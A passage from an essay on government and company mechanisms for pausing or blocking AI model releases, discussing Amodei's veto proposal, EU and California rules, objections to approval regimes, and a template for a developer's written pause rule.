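In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model that fails high safety standards. He based the proposal mainly on aviation. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

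In his November essay, Amodei went beyond releases and proposed speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and legal controls on the pace of frontier development. He still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Under Articles 92 and 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model and then ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is closer to a product recall than to an approval, because companies don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

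The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires something like a stopping boundary. According to METR's comparison of frameworks, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company that did this properly would have written down its next threshold before its next test.

California has made developers' own frameworks partly enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to write vaguely, since it's hard to violate a promise to "consider" pausing, so a law that punishes broken promises also needs to require specific ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, based on parts of its Preparedness Framework, explaining how its practices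 fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

### The case against approval

Delay is the most familiar objection. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Most of that time goes on trials rather than on the regulator's decision, and Carpenter and Ezell also attribute most of the cost to testing. AI tests are much faster than drug trials, but developers also release updates much faster. If a developer produced an update every two weeks and the regulator reviewed them one at a time, taking 30 days for each, the regulator would finish about 12 of the year's 26 updates. It would have to review only major changes, or approve a plan for routine ones as the FDA does for medical software, and someone would then have to define a major change.

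Another objection is that the companies could capture the regulator and make it serve their interests. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a good reputation with a drug regulator can bring faster approval, which rewards careful companies but also favours familiar ones. Anthropic published its own legislative proposal and intends to give it substantial financial backing. It may be right about the risks, but it would be helping to write the rules for its competitors. A captured regulator could be worse than none if it kept out new companies and reassured the public about models it had barely examined.

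Governments can also misuse a veto. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns against overly broad regulatory power, and Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism. A published standard would help with both problems because outsiders could compare each decision with it.

Writing that standard is harder. Anthropic changed its definition of the automated-research threshold in April and July 2026 and acknowledged in the policy that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to reach twice its normal speed, probably because of AI's own contribution. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. Anthropic decided in July that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research much faster just as other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It reasoned that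 the trend might continue, but researchers would depend on AI far more than before.

Computing is easier to measure, but a threshold based on it can miss dangerous models. OpenAI has pointed out that it can now improve models without major new training runs, so a small update could add a dangerous ability without reaching Amodei's threshold.

Amodei raises two older arguments against regulation: that regulators lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's harms become clear only when it is too late to control it easily. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for rules aimed at specific dangers. The five stops support him to some extent, since they followed actual break-ins, measured capabilities and a failed model as well as predictions. They don't show that a government would have decided better than the companies did. The best case for a veto is the narrower one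 that it would let a cautious developer stop without losing its place to a reckless one, provided the law covered both.

### What a written rule needs at a minimum

A developer can write a usable rule without waiting for a regulator. The example below uses the staged release described earlier, with an acceptable rate of 2 serious incidents per 10,000 sessions and an intolerable rate of 6.

| Element | Example |
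| --- | --- |
| Outcome | A serious incident, defined with borderline cases and judged by reviewers who don't know how close the count is to a limit |
| Threshold | Pause at 6 incidents in the first 10,000 sessions, 14 in 30,000 or 39 in 100,000; clear the model at 0, 8 or 33 or fewer |
| Schedule of looks | At those three points, and whenever a reviewer asks |
| Named decider | One person outside the product team, who must pause within 24 hours of a crossing |
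| Published override | Only the chief executive may overrule the pause, and the company publishes the count and the reasons within a week |
| What a retrained model repeats | The reserved tests with new questions, and the incident count from zero |

The outcome and threshold have to determine when a pause ends as well as when it starts. In this example, a paused model can resume only after it has been repaired and there is separate evidence on the repaired version. A set date or the developer's confidence isn't enough.

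Extra looks at the data are safe here because the limits come from the likelihood ratio. The developer should still count a skipped scheduled look as a failure, because otherwise it could avoid a bad result by not looking.

The override exists because any rule will sometimes be wrong. A model might cross the limit because of six incidents in one day, all caused by an attacker the company has since blocked. Publication discourages the company from using the override for convenience. If evidence is too dangerous to publish, the company could send it to its board and a regulator, much as CTTI recommends when a drug sponsor rejects its committee's advice.

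The last element need not delay urgent repairs. A developer should be able to replace a dangerously flawed version for its current users as soon as a short check shows that the repair hasn't made anything else obviously worse. But the developer should not release the repaired model to anyone else until it has passed the reserved tests and built up its own incident record.
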